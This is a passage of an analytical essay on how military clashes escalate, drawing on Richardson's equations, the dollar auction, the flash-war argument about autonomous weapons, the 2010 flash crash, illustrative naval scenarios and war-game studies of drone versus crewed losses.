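If the two sides respond at different ratios, the product of those ratios determines whether the fighting grows or dies out, as it does in Richardson's equations. Suppose A always hits back with 1.5 times the force it received. If B replies at 0.6, the product is 0.9 and the fighting dies out. If B replies at 0.8, the product is 1.2 and the fighting grows, even though B answers every blow with a smaller one and its government could truthfully say it had shown restraint throughout.

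The rule about speed holds only if everything speeds up together. In Richardson's model, multiplying all six constants by ten makes the race run ten times faster but leaves its outcome unchanged. Suppose instead that both states learn to react three times as fast while their restraints work at the old pace. In the case that settled, k and l rise from 1 to 3 while a and b stay at 2. Then kl is 9 and ab is 4, so the race runs away. Faster reactions are dangerous in this model when they outpace the restraints. The equations can't show whether automation also makes each reply larger in real systems.

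Slow decisions can also do harm. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a decision-making delay to an extended version of the model and finds that the peaceful balance becomes unstable once the delay passes a critical length. The result is either a "chronic arms race" or a "powder keg", depending on the constants. This mathematical result about arms races may not apply to exchanges of fire, but it counts against the assumption that a slower response is always safer.

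Measuring a real response ratio is harder. Nobody can say how many sunk boats equal one damaged shore battery, and each side tends to count its own losses more carefully than the enemy's. If two governments intend an exact match, but each overestimates the damage it has suffered by a fifth, the ratio is 1.2 and neither knows it. The ratio is also unlikely to stay constant. A government that answers a sinking with two sinkings may answer the loss of an air base with a telephone call, because it fears the next step more than it feared the last one. The arithmetic fits best when a fixed rule determines the reply.

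### The dollar auction

Leaders who weigh every step can still get caught in an escalation, as the economist Martin Shubik tried to show in 1971 with a party game. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay his bid and gets nothing.

Suppose that bids rise by five cents and that A has bid 95 cents and B a dollar. If A quits, he loses 95 cents. If he bids $1.05 and B quits, he pays $1.05 for a dollar and loses only five cents, so he would rather bid. B now stands to lose a whole dollar, so he reasons the same way. Whoever is behind can take the lead by adding ten cents to his own bid for a chance to win a dollar, which is worth doing whenever he thinks the chance of the other quitting is better than one in ten. The money already bid is lost either way, so the bet is as good at twenty dollars as at twenty cents, and the price can rise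 forever without making it more attractive to stop.

*Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes Shubik's report that the two bidders often paid three to five dollars between them. Shubik called the game "a paradigm for escalation", but he recommended playing it with a large crowd at a party "when spirits are high", so his evidence comes from people who were not at their most careful.

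O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, worked out what careful players with limited money would do. In his version they can't make deals or threats, they bid in multiples of five cents, and a player who would do equally well by bidding or not bidding stays out. If each has $2.50, the first player should open with 60 cents and the other should not bid.

The odd figure of 60 cents comes from working backwards from $2.50, a bid that nobody can beat. A player who has already bid $1.55 can reach $2.50 by adding 95 cents, which is worth it to win a dollar. His rival knows this, and if the rival has bid $1.50 or less, reaching $2.50 first would cost him at least another dollar, so he gives up. A bid of $1.55 therefore wins. But a player who has bid 60 cents can reach $1.55 by adding 95 cents, so by the same reasoning 60 cents wins too. The opener bids 60 cents and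 makes 40 cents, and the rival loses nothing because he doesn't bid.

O'Neill concluded that the auction is "not innately a trap" and that people get caught in it only because they bid irrationally. If he is right, two governments that understood their situation would avoid a bidding war, because one would make a firm opening move and the other would concede the prize.

His solution requires the players to know the budgets exactly, however. If each has $2.85, the same steps of 95 cents lead back to an opening bid of 95 cents. If each has $2.90, they lead back to 5 cents. A player who misjudges the budgets by a nickel can therefore open far too high or too low. States may know roughly how many missiles a rival has, but the relevant budget is how much loss its leaders would accept, and those leaders may not know that themselves.

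Later work made escalation look less like a mistake. Leininger (1989), in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, re-examined O'Neill's game and found new strategies for it. According to *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015), Leininger showed that escalation can occur among rational players who leave some of their choices to chance.

A simplified auction without budgets shows how this can happen. Suppose each player has a one-in-ten chance of quitting whenever he is behind. Each player then does equally well on average by bidding or quitting, so neither has a reason to change his behaviour. About one in seven auctions that open at five cents will reach a dollar, and about one in sixty will reach two dollars. Bids have no upper limit, but the bidding is certain to end eventually. A crisis like this would have no fixed stopping point,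 but it would not be infinite escalation, because at each step there is a real chance that one side will stop.

The economist Gabrielle Demange addressed the weakness in O'Neill's assumption about budgets. According to Waniek and colleagues, she proved that if the players are unsure of each other's strength, the only stable outcome may involve escalation. This uncertainty is much closer to the position of two governments in a crisis, which often fight partly to find out which is stronger.

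Waniek and colleagues studied what happens when a spiteful player, who wants his opponent to lose money, faces an unsuspecting one who follows O'Neill's strategy. When the budgets are equal, a strongly spiteful player can almost always make the other spend most of his money and still win the dollar. A player who cares only about hurting his opponent can, even with the smaller budget, make the opponent spend more than that budget. This is a problem for strategists who treat rivals as self-interested, because states at war often regard the enemy's losses as gains.

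### When endless bidding counts as rational

Finite budgets also change the game that Shubik described. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) points out that he analyzed only an auction "without a termination point", because an upper limit on the bids removes the effect that interested him. O'Neill's answer relies on reasoning that starts from the last possible bid, which an endless auction doesn't have.

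Lescanne and Perrinel (2010), in *On the Rationality of Escalation*, analysed the endless version with a method made for infinite structures. Each bid in their auction costs one more dollar, and the prize is worth more than a dollar. They looked for subgame perfect equilibria, which are sets of plans that no player would want to change at any point in the game, even points they never expect to reach.

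If B plans to stop at every turn, A should always bid, because one more dollar wins the prize. If A plans to bid at every turn, B should always stop, because he can never win. Each plan is therefore the best response to the other, and the same is true with the players' roles exchanged. But if both plan to stop at every turn, neither plan is a best response, because either player could win the prize with a single bid. Lescanne and Perrinel at first believed that these plans were best responses too, and changed their minds only when they failed to prove it in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

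Escalation follows if the players expect different equilibria. In the middle of the auction, A may reasonably think that B is about to give up for good, and B may think the same of A. Both then bid, and both can defend the decision. Lescanne and Perrinel conclude that stopping and going on are both rational at every step, provided nobody runs out of money. They assign no payoff to an auction in which both players bid for ever. Nobody ever pays or wins in such an auction, so they can't compare it with the alternatives.

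Their argument can justify each bid on its own, but the whole series is hard to defend. A's bid is sensible only if B will now stop, and B's next bid shows that A was wrong. A player who has been wrong fifty times and still expects immediate surrender has learned nothing from the other's behaviour. The argument also depends on more than the lack of a last move. The same study examines an endless version of the "centipede", a game in which two players take turns to end the game or continue it, and both could do better by continuing for a while. The only equilibrium it found in that game was for both players to stop at every turn.

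No bidding war takes place when the money is limited, but critics of the older work sometimes overstate the effect of that limit. *A simple case of rationality of escalation* (2013) describes never starting as the only rational decision in any finite version, but in O'Neill's version somebody bids once.

Arsenals are finite, so on a strict reading the endless auction exists only in mathematics. But Lescanne and Perrinel suggest that people in experiments bid so high because nobody has told them the game must end, so they treat it as endless. Governments early in a crisis could make the same mistake if running out of forces seems too remote to base plans on. Two nuclear-armed states near the top of the escalation ladder seem less likely to make it, because the end is close and both can see it.

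The auction resembles a crisis in that governments commit money and lives they will not get back. But rivals in a crisis can usually talk, which O'Neill's rules forbid. Conversable Economist notes that two bidders could agree to stop and share the dollar, and the mutual withdrawal of missiles in 1962 was roughly that kind of bargain. A bidder can also quit and lose to his rival, which spares them both a larger loss.

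The most important difference between the auction and a war is that each new bid adds about the same amount, while the next step in a war may bring far greater losses than the last. Suppose each bid had to be double the one before, running 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 cents. The player at 40 cents would have to bid $1.60 to regain the lead. He would be adding $1.20 to win a dollar, so he would stop. Steep escalation can therefore create a stopping point when leaders compare the losses from the next step with the value of the prize, but not if the prize grows along with the losses, as it can when leaders have staked their reputations on not backing down.

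## Can fast automated responses take a clash out of leaders' hands?

Leaders can weigh the next loss against the prize only if they get to decide before the loss happens. According to the flash-war argument, automated weapons could take that chance away. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, explains the argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He imagines thousands of drones on each side of a front, adjusting to one another faster than any operator can follow. Commanders might still change the drones' general instructions, but they couldn't intervene in the fighting as it happened.

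Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how such a war might start. Two states in a severe crisis have moved swarms of drones close to each other. A swarm that waits for instructions may not survive an attack, so its software must react to any sign of one within a fraction of a second, by dodging or shooting. The software could react to a false sign, such as sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sharp turn by a drone on the other side, or a sensor failure.

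Neither state can rule this out by testing. Each can try its swarm against a copy of what it thinks the enemy has, but the enemy keeps its real software secret and can change it overnight. The two programs therefore interact for the first time in the crisis. Altmann and Sauer, who want a ban on autonomous weapons, conclude that the outcome would be unpredictable and could turn a crisis into a war.

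Unpredictable behaviour does not necessarily lead to escalation, though, since two untested programs might both retreat at the first surprise. To explain why they would be more likely to fire, Altmann and Sauer point to each side's fear of losing its swarm before using it. A navy with cheap drones and plenty of spares would have less to fear, and could let them dodge and wait.

Competition may push armed forces to delegate more to machines than they would like. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2016 that the United States would let machines decide to kill only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he conceded that an authoritarian rival might delegate more, and that the United States would then have to work out how to compete. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside,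 2023) describes a loop in which AI speeds up combat and faster combat makes commanders more dependent on AI. In Richardson's terms, reactions would speed up but restraints would not.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre, Altmann and Sauer, and Hendrycks and colleagues all cite the same precedent, an afternoon when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Prices were already falling that day because investors were worried about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index.

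*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a report by staff at the two American market regulators, reconstructs what followed. The firm had set its program to sell at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within milliseconds, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

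By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. According to the official account quoted by Mother Jones (2010), sellers other than the fast traders and middlemen had by then sold over 80,000 contracts net, while buyers outside those two groups had taken only about 50,000. Share indices that had been down about 4 per cent fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes. The Dow Jones dropped by nearly 1,000 points, and Hendrycks and colleagues say a trillion dollars in value briefly vanished.

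At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, even though nobody had fixed the program that set off the fall. It kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the Dow closed 348 points down.

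Individual shares took longer to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some of them, but orders went to other exchanges that had not. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange and had its own conduct to defend, reported that a share in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini began to recover. Nasdaq cancelled trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from the market. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which temporarily stop trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well, but warned that it might be too short after major news.

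### A market with no exchange

The crash supports the flash-war argument in one respect. Programs that each followed an ordinary commercial instruction together produced a result that nobody wanted, before most people knew about it. Altmann and Sauer give a smaller example from April 2011, when two booksellers' programs on Amazon pushed the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. One program set its price just below its rival's and the other set its price about 27 per cent above, so the price rose with every round. An exchange of fire grows in the same way when the product of the two sides' response ratios exceeds one. The price climbed for weeks, without anyone buying the book, until one of the sellers intervened.

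Two hostile navies, however, have no equivalent of the exchange that handled E-mini trades. Every trade passed through that one company's computers, which could stop buyers and sellers at the same instant, and all of them had accepted its rules in advance. A's commanders may be able to switch off their own weapons, but they can't switch off B's. Scharre made this objection in Foreign Policy (2018), and he told 80,000 Hours that there is no good way to "call timeout" in war. Altmann and Sauer add that no authority above states can enforce shared rules. Even in a regulated market, when one exchange slowed trading in Accenture, orders went to the others.

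Markets can also undo some of the damage. Nasdaq could cancel a sale made at one cent, but a sinking is permanent. A falling price also attracts buyers, which is partly why a five-second pause was enough, whereas a navy that has just lost ten boats has no similar reason to become less hostile.

In one way, though, a battle should be easier to stop than a market crash. Traders who switched off their programs on 6 May made the crash worse, because they left fewer buyers in the market. But if B's boats fire only when fired upon, A can end the exchange alone by leaving B's last shot unanswered. This wouldn't work if B's boats had orders to destroy A's fleet, because they would keep attacking after A stopped shooting.

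### Sixteen minutes in the strait

In the following illustrative scenario, A and B are again patrolling the strait with uncrewed boats, and each has armed its coast. Times are in minutes and seconds from the first mistake.

| Time | What happens | Authority already delegated | What would stop the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | One of B's boats swerves to avoid driftwood. Software on A's boat classes the turn as an attack run. | To identify threats without a person checking | A second sensor, or an operator who looks at the camera |
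| 0:04 | A's boat fires and sinks B's boat. | To shoot first in self-defence | A rule that an empty boat must warn, retreat or wait until the other side fires |
| 0:10 | B's other boats return fire and sink two of A's. | To attack the source of incoming fire | A rule that boats withdraw after a loss and report it |
| 1:10 | A's shore station releases 60 drones under a standing order to attack every B vessel within 20 km, crewed or not. | To treat the loss of boats as permission to attack ships that have not fired | An officer who must approve the release, or a recall signal during the flight |
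| 12:00 | B's software traces the swarm to launch sites on A's coast and fires missiles, which kill the crews there at 16:00. | To strike another country's territory | A requirement that ministers approve any strike on land |

The first three steps need little new technology. Scharre says that since at least the 1980s, some armed forces have had air and missile defences that can fire by themselves once a crew has switched them to automatic. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced systems already aim at the source of incoming fire. These weapons have been used little in automatic mode, but there have been mistakes, such as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

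The last two steps require much more delegation. Someone in A's government must have agreed that the loss of two empty boats justifies an attack on crewed ships, and someone in B's must have agreed that software may bomb another country. There is little public evidence that any state has delegated that much authority to software. The flash-war argument is therefore plausible for a clash between machines at sea, but much more speculative once the clash reaches people on land.

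Most of the sixteen minutes passes while weapons are in the air. Drones flying at 120 km/h need ten minutes to cover 20 km, and missiles flying at 900 km/h need four minutes to cover 60 km. Automation has removed the delay before each decision but not the delay between launch and impact, and an officer could use those ten minutes to recall the swarm if it could receive the order. But it may have no radio link. Altmann and Sauer explain that autonomous weapons are attractive partly because they can operate without one, which an enemy could jam or hijack. If a designer removes the link to protect the swarm, the officer can't recall it.

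A rule either permits the next reply or forbids it, so similar mistakes would tend to stop at the same step each time, or not stop at all. If each of the four steps after the first instead followed half the time, one misclassified boat in sixteen would lead to missile strikes. A navy that misclassified one boat a week would then cause about three such strikes a year.

### Red lines and retaliation in code

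In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, the cascade of drone attacks depends on how far apart the red lines are. The paper also suggests why governments might move those lines closer together. In its scenario, leaders show toughness during negotiations by tightening their defence rules and writing them directly into the drones' software. The rules apply narrowly at first, but they require excessive counterattacks.

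Suppose the strait is 40 km wide, and each side's drones attack any foreign craft within 10 km of their own coast. This leaves 20 km of open water in the middle, where either fleet can chase an intruder away without crossing the other's line. If both governments move their lines out to 20 km to look firm, each makes only a modest change to a defensive rule, but together they remove the open water where a chase could end. A drone that pursues an intruder past the middle of the strait then sets off the other side's response, which may be to pursue it back. A line that exists only in code also isn't a limit in Schelling's sense, because the other side can't see it.

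The scenario is only partly a flash war. Each attack is quick, but the conflicts multiply over a longer period, so leaders have time to change the rules. They find this hard in practice and fear that their own voters will see it as weakness. Their machines keep fighting as the population dies. The *Taxonomy* presents this as a possibility to avoid and does not estimate how likely it is.

Unlike a red line, which responds to a border crossing, a rule of automatic retaliation responds to an attack. A government might want one because guaranteed retaliation should deter attackers, and because an enemy can't prevent it by bombing headquarters first. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if several states adopt such rules, an accident or a false alarm could grow into full-scale war before anyone intervenes. As evidence that governments are willing to automate retaliation, they cite MonsterMind, a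 system that the US National Security Agency was developing when a leak exposed it in 2014. It was supposed to detect and block cyberattacks on American infrastructure automatically, and there were suggestions that it might later strike back without human involvement. But a possible future feature of a cyber-defence program is weak evidence that states would automate missile strikes.

The argument about misplaced blame is stronger. AI could help attackers hide where a cyberattack came from, so a state might retaliate against a country that had nothing to do with it. If retaliation is automatic, an official who doubts the evidence has no chance to wait for more, and a mistake brings a new country into the conflict.

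### The argument in Chinese

Scharre uses the phrase "battlefield singularity", which he credits to Chinese scholars, for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human control. His ideas have also reached Chinese readers through Zhu Qichao and Long Kun, who helped translate his book *Army of None* and reviewed it in *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will change future war", 2019). Both worked at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology at the time.

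They use the term 闪战, literally "flash war", and, following Scharre, say it is most likely in cyberspace, where systems interact in microseconds, as they do on a stock market. They argue that fully autonomous weapons could make a crisis less stable because people might be unable to control automatic escalation and might be unable to end the war. They also recall a letter that Khrushchev sent Kennedy during the Cuban crisis, warning that if both men kept pulling on the rope, they would tighten the knot until neither could untie it. In this account, a machine that doesn't understand what the leaders want might keep escalating.

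The review also gives arguments on the other side. Weapons that need no communications link give an enemy less reason to begin a war by attacking satellites. Leaders who regard autonomous weapons as unpredictable may also be more careful around them, an idea that Scharre calls the "mad robot theory". Zhu and Long consider the overall effect on stability unsettled. They accuse Scharre of American bias on other subjects, including his remarks about China, but raise no such complaint about flash war. Their review shows that researchers inside the Chinese military take the danger seriously, but it mostly relays Scharre's reasoning, so it is not independent support for the argument.

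### Ammunition, authority and distance

An automated clash can use only the weapons within reach. Once A's shore station has released its 60 drones, it can't respond again until somebody brings more. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that very small drones carry a few hundred grams at most and have little power, so larger craft may have to bring them close to their targets. Scharre adds that production, transport and maintenance will still limit armed forces, whatever software they use. The fighting in the strait would therefore end when the boats, drones and missiles in range ran out.

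But that limit could be high. Ukraine needs roughly one pilot for each drone in the air, whereas one person might launch an autonomous swarm of a hundred. Scharre expects opening attacks to grow as a result, perhaps to thousands of drones and missiles at once. Limited supplies would then do more to shorten the clash than to reduce the destruction.

Commanders can also keep wider strikes under their own control. According to Scharre, senior American officers usually say they want humans in the loop, although official US policy doesn't require it. He expects only isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, and the Zaporizhzhia strike would fit that forecast. He thinks something like fully automated large-scale war is thirty or forty years away, mainly because armed forces are slow to change how they fight. In the strait, one officer with authority over the swarm could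 end the chain at the fourth step if she had time to do more than approve the recommendation on her screen.

Finally, a war can still unfold slowly when its battles are fast. Missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, but Scharre thinks that a full missile exchange would last several hours and that even a rapid invasion would take days. When A's ministers learn that missiles have killed people on their coast, they still have to decide what to do next. They may be angry, badly informed and under pressure from the public, but leaders in many earlier crises were too.

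Zhu and Long repeat an example that Scharre uses as a warning. British and American troops fought the battle of New Orleans in January 1815 because they had not heard that negotiators in Europe had signed a peace treaty two weeks earlier. Leaders who wanted to stop could not reach their own forces, as might happen with a swarm that has no radio. But they still had control over the war as a whole, which ended when both governments ratified the treaty.

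The flash-war argument survives these objections only if several conditions hold together. Both sides must have automated their replies and placed the weapons near each other, since Altmann and Sauer accept that their mechanism would not operate against an opponent without autonomous weapons. The weapons must be authorized to continue past the first clash and attack targets that a government can't ignore, such as crewed ships or its own territory, and both sides must have enough loaded weapons within range to get that far. For escalation to be infinite, leaders must also either be unable to recall their forces or prefer to continue each time they learn what has happened. Dead crews and public anger might produce that preference, but speed alone can't.

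Cyberspace comes closest to meeting these conditions. Scharre expects attackers and defenders there to hand control to machines much sooner than armies will, because they compete on speed much as financial traders do. Malicious code is easy to copy and crosses a border in less than a second, and Russian attacks have disabled Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. But the damage is often easier to repair than damage from a physical attack. When Russian military hackers broke into Ukraine's power grid in 2015, more than 200,000 people lost electricity for several hours, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could become a missile war without a further human decision only if someone had connected the cyber systems to the missiles in advance.

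## Does using machines in place of people make a crisis more likely to escalate?

Navies buy uncrewed boats partly because they can accept losing them. This could change the course of a crisis even if an officer steered every boat by remote control. A government may take risks with machines that it would never take with sailors, but it may also care much less about losing a machine.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

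In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that wars will become more frequent as machines replace soldiers. Much of the political damage that a war does to an attacking government at home comes from the deaths of its soldiers. If the government sends machines, it can start or continue a fight with fewer deaths to justify to the public. This makes it easier to invade a weak opponent, and it encourages small clashes between equals that could grow. The argument applies even if people choose every target, so strict human control over every shot wouldn't solve the problem. Better weapons would make it worse because they could replace more people.

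A weak state that can't kill the attacker's soldiers, because machines have replaced them, may look for other ways to hurt the attacker. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mention terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. A war that was expected to do the attacker little harm could then spread to its own cities.

In the dollar auction, bidders had a reason to quit when the bids rose steeply. A government that loses only machines is like a bidder making small bids. It may never suffer a loss large enough to force it to reconsider, so the clash might last longer.

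Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue this but don't test it. Research on remotely piloted drones gives it some support. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, says that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making force look less risky to the government using them. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and members of the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. These studies are good evidence about willingness, but they don't show how many extra clashes follow.

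### What a machine's move tells the other side

When a crewed ship opens fire, the other side can assume that somebody aboard decided to shoot, with or without orders. An autonomous boat may fire because its government ordered an attack, because a sensor failed, or because its software produced a tactic that its commanders hadn't foreseen. Leys (2018) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that a military might not be able to predict when its own weapons would shoot first. If A's navy doesn't know why its boat fired, it will struggle to explain the shot to B.

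B could then mistake an ordered attack for a malfunction, which may invite another attack, or mistake a malfunction for an ordered attack and retaliate against a government that didn't want a fight.

In 2016 a Pentagon advisory board raised the idea of fitting autonomous weapons with a "black box" that records the reasons for their actions. Leys sees only limited value in a report written after the shooting has started, and a state would also have to trust a recording supplied by its adversary. He doesn't expect experience to remove the uncertainty either, because each side will keep replacing its software and a perfectly predictable weapon would be easy to beat.

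Machines may also be poor at showing that a government is willing to fight. Schelling observed that a small American garrison in an allied country couldn't stop a mass invasion, but the deaths of its soldiers would make it very hard for an American president to stay out of the war. Leys applies this to the border between North and South Korea. If robot sentries replaced the American soldiers there, both countries might doubt that the United States would fight, and North Korea might attack in the mistaken belief that it wouldn't. Robots that served beside the soldiers wouldn't cause this problem, and Leys thinks they might slightly strengthen the American commitment.

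The United States could make robot sentries more convincing by programming them to attack if enough North Korean troops crossed the border, and to cut contact with their commanders when they did. Nobody could then call them off. But a computer fault or a large military exercise might also trigger an attack, so the same programming that made the sentries convincing could start an accidental war.

A government may slow its attacks to show that it is willing to talk. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the defence researcher Burgess Laird warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to attack. They might also mistake a show of resolve for preparation to strike. Clausewitz observed that when one side does less, the other has a reason to do less too, but software of this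 kind would not ease off in response.

Laird's commentary is about hypothetical weapons in a future confrontation between the United States and Russia. He accepts that people often misread signals too. A programmer could write a rule to make a weapon hold fire during a lull. But an enemy who learned of the rule could fake a lull to regroup, so armed forces would be tempted to leave it out.

### Two crises in the South China Sea

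Leys built five fictional crises around weapons similar to ones that armed forces had already deployed or prototyped. In one, after months of hostile rhetoric, China announces that it will enforce an air defence zone over disputed islands in the South China Sea. The United States rejects the zone and sends patrols through it to reassure its allies. A Chinese drone harasses one patrol, an F-35 fighter escorted by four autonomous drones. It comes so close that one escort's software classes it as an imminent danger to the F-35. The aircraft are too close for the escort to shoot, so it rams the Chinese drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness, and both increase their uncrewed patrols.

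Nobody has died in Leys's fictional crisis, so he expects less public demand for revenge than if the collision had killed a pilot. He notes that Iran's detention of ten US Navy sailors in January 2016 caused an outcry, but the American public hardly reacted when China seized one of the navy's underwater drones that December. The low stakes also allow both governments in his scenario to send more patrols, however, and each patrol is another chance for two unfamiliar programs to meet. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises like this one more likely but less dangerous. The absence of deaths in his scenario is partly luck, since debris could have hit the F-35 and killed its pilot.

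In another of his crises, an autonomous American aircraft fires first because its software classifies a Chinese air-defence radar as hostile. The clash destroys both machines and the records that might have explained their behaviour. Each government blames the other, and war follows. Within days, the two sides have wrecked much of each other's satellite communications in the Pacific. Before these losses, the United States had sent out a handful of stealthy autonomous submarines with orders to sink any Chinese warship they encountered.

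Two weeks later the UN brokers a ceasefire. One of the submarines, which has not received word of it, sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials have to admit that they can't call off the rest until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

Both governments had reached a point where they preferred to stop, but the fighting continued. Leys draws on Schelling's view that a state trying to coerce another must make both its threats and its assurances believable. China has little reason to accept a ceasefire if American weapons will keep sinking its ships. However, this outcome depends on an open-ended order. If the order had expired after ten days, the cruiser would have survived. The submarines would also eventually run out of torpedoes, so the greater danger is that China would resume the war in response to their attacks.

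Uncertainty about a machine can also help a government back down. Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery near Syria shooting down a Turkish jet, after which Russia says the targeting software may have malfunctioned. The United States can't check this, but it doesn't want to fight Russia, so it can use the possible accident as a reason to seek inspections instead of launching strikes. Leys notes that leaders might still retaliate to protect their credibility.

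Governments can blame a malfunction even when no autonomous weapons are involved. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a crewed British surveillance plane over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a technical fault, and Britain publicly accepted the explanation, although later press reports said the pilot had been trying to hit the plane. Both governments wanted to avoid a war, and a malfunction was an explanation they could both accept.

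### The same attack, with and without a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The political scientist Lin-Greenberg begins his study with this contrast. Two incidents can't show that the crew made the difference, so he ran a war game in which he could change whether the aircraft had a crew and keep the rest the same.

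He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as planners at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia disputes territory with Dakastan, an American ally. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage falls inside Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane, an MC-12 Liberty, and that all four people aboard had died.

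| | Teams that lost a drone | Teams that lost a crewed plane |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 4 | 3 |
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Typical response | Diplomatic protest, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts, a show of force | Strikes on air defences or on forces blocking a recovery mission |
| Wreckage or remains | One team would recover or destroy the wreckage "if easy" | Two teams sent forces into Katunia for the bodies |

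Seven teams are too few for much statistical analysis, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of what they lost, the chance that those three would be exactly the teams that lost a crew was one in 35.

The players' discussions help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone made jokes, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. They also worried, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, that doing nothing would encourage further attacks. But they saw strikes as too likely to provoke Katunia, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." When a crew had died, an Army colonel declared that "The gloves are off," and players said they were obliged to bring back the dead. Even these teams tried to limit the damage. One chose to bomb military hangars because it thought few people would be inside.

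Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers using a similar story. He varied whether the aircraft had a pilot and, if so, whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued. Officers therefore seem to regard an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself, even when the pilot survives.

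This is the best evidence that using machines can dampen a crisis, but it covers only one move. No opposing team played Katunia, so nobody answered the proposed strikes or exploited the milder responses. All the players had military backgrounds, and elected leaders might pay more attention to voters. The drone was also remotely piloted and was the target of the attack, so the teams never had to decide how to respond to a machine that had opened fire by itself. A separate RAND war game came closer to that problem.

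Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a state keeps losing drones, especially if it doesn't have many. In another war game, he found players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. A mild response may therefore calm one crisis but encourage later attacks. In a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he said drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

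### The strike that Trump called off

On 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American Global Hawk, a large remotely piloted surveillance aircraft, near the Strait of Hormuz. According to USIP (2019), a Washington institute that collected both governments' statements, an American general placed the aircraft in international airspace, about 34 km from the Iranian coast. Iran published coordinates that it said were inside its territory.

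The two governments also described the motive differently. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards called the attack a "clear, decisive, firm and accurate message". President Trump said he found it hard to believe the attack was intentional and blamed somebody "loose and stupid". Vice President Pence doubted that Iran's highest leaders had approved it. Although Iran had openly claimed the attack, American leaders could still treat it as a possible mistake by a subordinate.

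Trump's advisers proposed strikes on three sites in Iran. Accounts differ about how close the attack came to happening. USIP quotes an official saying that planes were already in the air and Trump saying that they weren't. According to the reconstruction in *How Many People Will Be Killed?* (Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann, 2019), Trump asked for the likely death toll when officers came for his final approval. They told him 150, and he decided that this was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

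That explanation is Trump's own, and other pressures also favored restraint. Democratic leaders in Congress had urged caution that afternoon, and the television host Tucker Carlson had privately argued against a war. Trump was also growing frustrated with John Bolton, his national security adviser, who wanted a strike. Still, on the day of the attack, before he called off the strike, Trump said that an American aboard would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with sanctions and, as Lin-Greenberg notes, a cyberattack.

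Iran said it had held back as well. According to one of its commanders, an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people aboard had entered Iranian airspace alongside the drone, and his forces chose not to shoot at it. If this is true, both governments treated the loss of life as a threshold, and Iran could shoot down the drone without crossing that threshold.

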